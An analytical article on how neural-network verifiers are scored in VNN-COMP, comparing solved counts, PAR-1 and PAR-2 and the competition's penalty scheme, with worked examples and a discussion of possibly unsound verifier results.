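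The VGGNet16 results from VNN-COMP 2026 show that a verifier's average time on the queries it answered can be misleading. The benchmark has 18 queries on a large image classifier. α,β-CROWN answered all 18, averaging about 190 seconds per query, and PyRAT answered 15, averaging about 40 seconds. Yet α,β-CROWN was two to four times as fast as PyRAT on at least 14 of the 15 queries that both answered. Its average is higher because it also answered three queries that took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each.

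A mean over the queries that both verifiers solved removes this bias, but it ignores the queries that only one of them solved. It works best when the verifiers solve nearly the same queries. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 112 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries both with its standard splitting rule and with lookahead, which reduced the mean from 19.5 to 16.5 seconds.

### What each measure does with the tail

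The number solved depends on the survival curve S(t) only at the time limit L. PAR-1 is the area under the curve up to L, and PAR-2 adds L × S(L) to that area. None of these scores depends on what happens after the limit, so a query that needs one more second counts the same as one that needs another year.

When many queries time out, PAR-2 mostly measures the number of timeouts. Timeouts make up 92% of the 1,242-second PAR-2 for pseudo-impact. On NAP, another benchmark in the same study, Marabou with an older splitting rule solved only 30 of 235 queries, and timeouts make up 99.9% of its PAR-2. Differences in speed on the solved queries barely affect such a score.

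If a cactus plot shows that one verifier has solved at least as many queries as another at every time, that verifier also does at least as well on PAR-1, PAR-2 and any other PAR. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the limit and the measure. The plot sorts each verifier's times separately, though, so the fiftieth points on two curves may refer to different queries.

When two verifiers solve nearly the same number of queries, a comparison should also report how many queries only one of them solved. On one set of 500 queries about digit images, the verifier solved 298 with the pseudo-impact rule and 295 with the lookahead rule. The results could have differed on only three queries, or on dozens, with each rule solving about half of them. Either would be weak evidence that one rule is better.

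### When a longer limit changes the winner

In a hypothetical comparison, verifier A answers many queries quickly but has a heavy tail, with S(t) = t^(−0.25) from one second onwards. Verifier B answers fewer queries early on, but its running times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 300 seconds, so S(t) = e^(−t/300).

| Measure | A, 100 s limit | B, 100 s limit | A, 1,000 s limit | B, 1,000 s limit |
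|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 68% | 28% | 82% | 96% |
| Mean on solved queries | 15 s | 47 s | 72 s | 263 s |
| PAR-1 | 42 s | 85 s | 237 s | 289 s |
| PAR-2 | 73 s | 157 s | 415 s | 325 s |

With a limit of 100 seconds, A does better than B on every measure. The curves cross at about 460 seconds. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, B solves more queries and has the better PAR-2, but A still has the better PAR-1.

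Real rankings can depend on the limit too. On VGGNet16, where the limits average 1,200 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 18 queries, vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, all four would have tied at 15.

PAR-2 scores computed with different time limits are not comparable, even for the same verifier. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, point out that a penalized average can fall when the limit rises, because fewer runs incur the penalty. If every query takes 110 seconds, raising the limit from 100 to 120 seconds lowers PAR-2 from 200 to 110 seconds.

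The shape of the tail determines when this happens. The derivative of PAR-2 with respect to L is 2S(L) + L × S′(L). For a power law t^(−a), this equals (2 − a) × S(L), so PAR-2 falls only if a is greater than 2. As the limit increases, PAR-2 for verifier A rises indefinitely. For verifier B, it peaks at 341 seconds when the limit is 600 seconds and then declines, although the verifier hasn't changed.

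### How VNN-COMP keeps score

In VNN-COMP, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers divide each verifier's total on a benchmark by the best total on that benchmark and multiply by 100, counting negative totals as 0. A verifier's final score is the sum of these normalized scores over all benchmarks.

Dividing by the best total gives queries in small benchmarks much more weight. One answer is worth 8.3 points on cersyve, which has 12 queries, but 0.09 on safeNLP, which has 1,080. α,β-CROWN beat vibecheck by 65 points in the main track, and 39 of those came from 14 extra counterexamples on the traffic-sign benchmark.

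The penalty discourages guessing, because a guess gains points on average only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right, assuming the organizers catch every error. α,β-CROWN lost first place on SoundnessBench because of one answer judged incorrect. It scored 440 points with 59 correct answers, while vibecheck scored 530 with 53. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks. If its 94 penalized answers had been timeouts, it would have finished with about 1,866 points and taken third place from PyRAT, which had 1,814.

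In its early years, VNN-COMP gave faster verifiers extra points. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the 2023 edition dropped this bonus and raised the penalty for wrong answers to 150 points. The 2025 and 2026 editions had no time bonus either.

Without a speed bonus, developers have good reason to use the whole time limit. α,β-CROWN's answers on VGGNet16 scored the same after 1,100 seconds as after nine, and NeuralSAT lost no points for taking at least 11 seconds on each ACAS Xu proof. This scoring suits users who need as many answers as possible by a fixed deadline, but it gives little help to someone who checks a network after every training run and needs quick answers.

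A bonus for the fastest verifier would encourage developers to save fractions of a second on easy queries. On one ACAS Xu query, ACT took 1.02 seconds, PyRAT 1.11 and nnenum 1.12. These times exclude start-up, which takes ACT and PyRAT several times as long, so a small error in measuring start-up could change which verifier would win the bonus.

### When a missing tail may be an error

A verifier that wrongly reports difficult queries as proved can appear to have no tail. This may be true of ACT, which reported 200 proofs on ViT in 2026, each taking only 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN also proved 123 of these queries, taking from 1.3 to over 70 seconds, so at most 77 of ACT's proofs are unconfirmed by another verifier.

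Nearly equal times can occur without anything being wrong, because one pass of bound computation takes about as long on every image. Many of α,β-CROWN's own quickest ViT proofs took about 1.4 seconds. But the benchmark filters out easy proofs, so ACT's bounds would have to be much tighter than CROWN's for a similar amount of computation. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 queries, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, though this is weak evidence because the CIFAR-100 networks are more than 30 times larger and have a different design.

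ACT's ten incorrect answers elsewhere are also hard to interpret. Seven were on violated queries in the distribution-shift benchmark, where ACT either claimed a proof or gave a counterexample that failed the check. The other three were on ACAS Xu. Judging from the totals, at least two of these three were on robust queries, so the errors on those queries must have been invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

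Ladner and colleagues gave ACT full marks on ViT because no other verifier produced a valid counterexample. The competition does not check proofs, so its results cannot confirm that ACT's answers are correct. The organizers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Five valid counterexamples would have put ACT behind α,β-CROWN on this benchmark, but the filter against easy counterexamples makes them unlikely to be found.

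The uncertainty also affects the other verifiers' scores. ACT's total set the maximum for ViT, so α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points instead of 100. Leaving ACT out of this benchmark would not change the order of the top three or move ACT from tenth place overall.

Running ACT on vision transformers with hidden counterexamples, such as those Zhou and colleagues built, would be a direct test. ACT did not enter the SoundnessBench part of the 2026 competition. A longer attack on the 77 queries that α,β-CROWN left unresolved could also disprove some of ACT's answers, but a failed attack would not confirm them.

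Marabou came second overall in 2023, but according to Brix and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that its competition version could give unsound results on the ViT benchmark. Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the query to the optimizer Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Marabou's developers were still investigating when the report came out. The discovery is a good reason to recheck Marabou's 2023 ViT proofs before relying on them, but it does not show how many were wrong.

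### How much is an answer worth?

The organizers of the 2009 SAT Competition asked whether speed can make up for a missing answer. Suppose one solver answers 100 problems in 1,000 seconds in total and another answers the same 100 in 100 seconds, but the slower solver also answers one problem that the faster one does not. PAR-2 ranks the slower solver higher whenever the time limit is above 900 seconds. The organizers thought the right choice probably depended on the user.

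Graham and colleagues start from six assumptions about rational preferences, for example that a sooner answer is never worse than a later one. They prove that anyone who accepts these assumptions must rank solvers by the average value of a function that falls as running time rises and reaches its minimum at the time limit.

In this framework, counting solved queries means that an answer is worth the same at any time before the limit. PAR-c also implies a value for each answer, which we can express in seconds of computing time. A failed run uses L seconds and yields no answer. If an answer is worth v seconds, the failure costs L + v in total, and setting this equal to c × L gives

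v = (c − 1) × L

Under PAR-2, a run that times out therefore scores one full time limit worse than a run that finishes just before the limit. That difference is half an hour in the Marabou experiments, but only 100 seconds when the limit is 100 seconds. Under PAR-10, the difference is nine time limits.

On NN4Sys, lookahead is the better choice however much an answer is worth, because it solved more queries in less total computing time. On the 500 digit queries, it used about 800 seconds less but solved three fewer, so it is better only if an answer is worth less than about 270 seconds of computing time. Lookahead is slightly ahead on PAR-1, at 769 seconds compared with 770, but behind on PAR-2, at 1,507 compared with 1,498.

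PAR-1 sets v to zero, which assumes that solving the problem has no value. Graham and colleagues call this assumption ridiculous, but a sensible interpretation of PAR-1 follows from their own analysis of uncertain deadlines. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to L, an answer at time t is still useful with probability 1 − t/L. Ranking verifiers by the average of this probability gives the same order as PAR-1.

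They recommend an exponential distribution for someone who knows only the average deadline, because it adds the fewest assumptions. The next table shows scores for the invented verifiers A and B under three kinds of deadline. Each score is the probability that the verifier answers in time.

| Deadline | Chance that an answer at time t is in time | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 s | 1 before 1,000 s, then 0 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
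| Equally likely at any time up to 1,000 s | 1 − t/1,000, then 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 s on average, otherwise unknown | e^(−t/1,000) | 0.78 | 0.77 |

B is clearly better with a fixed deadline, but A is slightly better with either uncertain deadline because it returns many answers almost immediately.

These scores are also easier to estimate than a mean running time when the tail is heavy. Very late answers have almost no value, so the score hardly depends on how long the slowest runs would have taken. With an exponential deadline averaging 100 seconds, the formula of Graham and colleagues requires about 670 runs of at most 300 seconds each to estimate the score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This holds even if the mean running time is infinite.

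The choice of value function also mattered in their experiments with SAT solvers. They compared 972 configurations of the solver minisat on about 20,000 problems, chose the best configuration under one value function and scored it under another. The mismatch lost less than 1% of the achievable value for some pairs of functions, but 37% for the worst pair. When they rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition, each function they tried produced a different top three.
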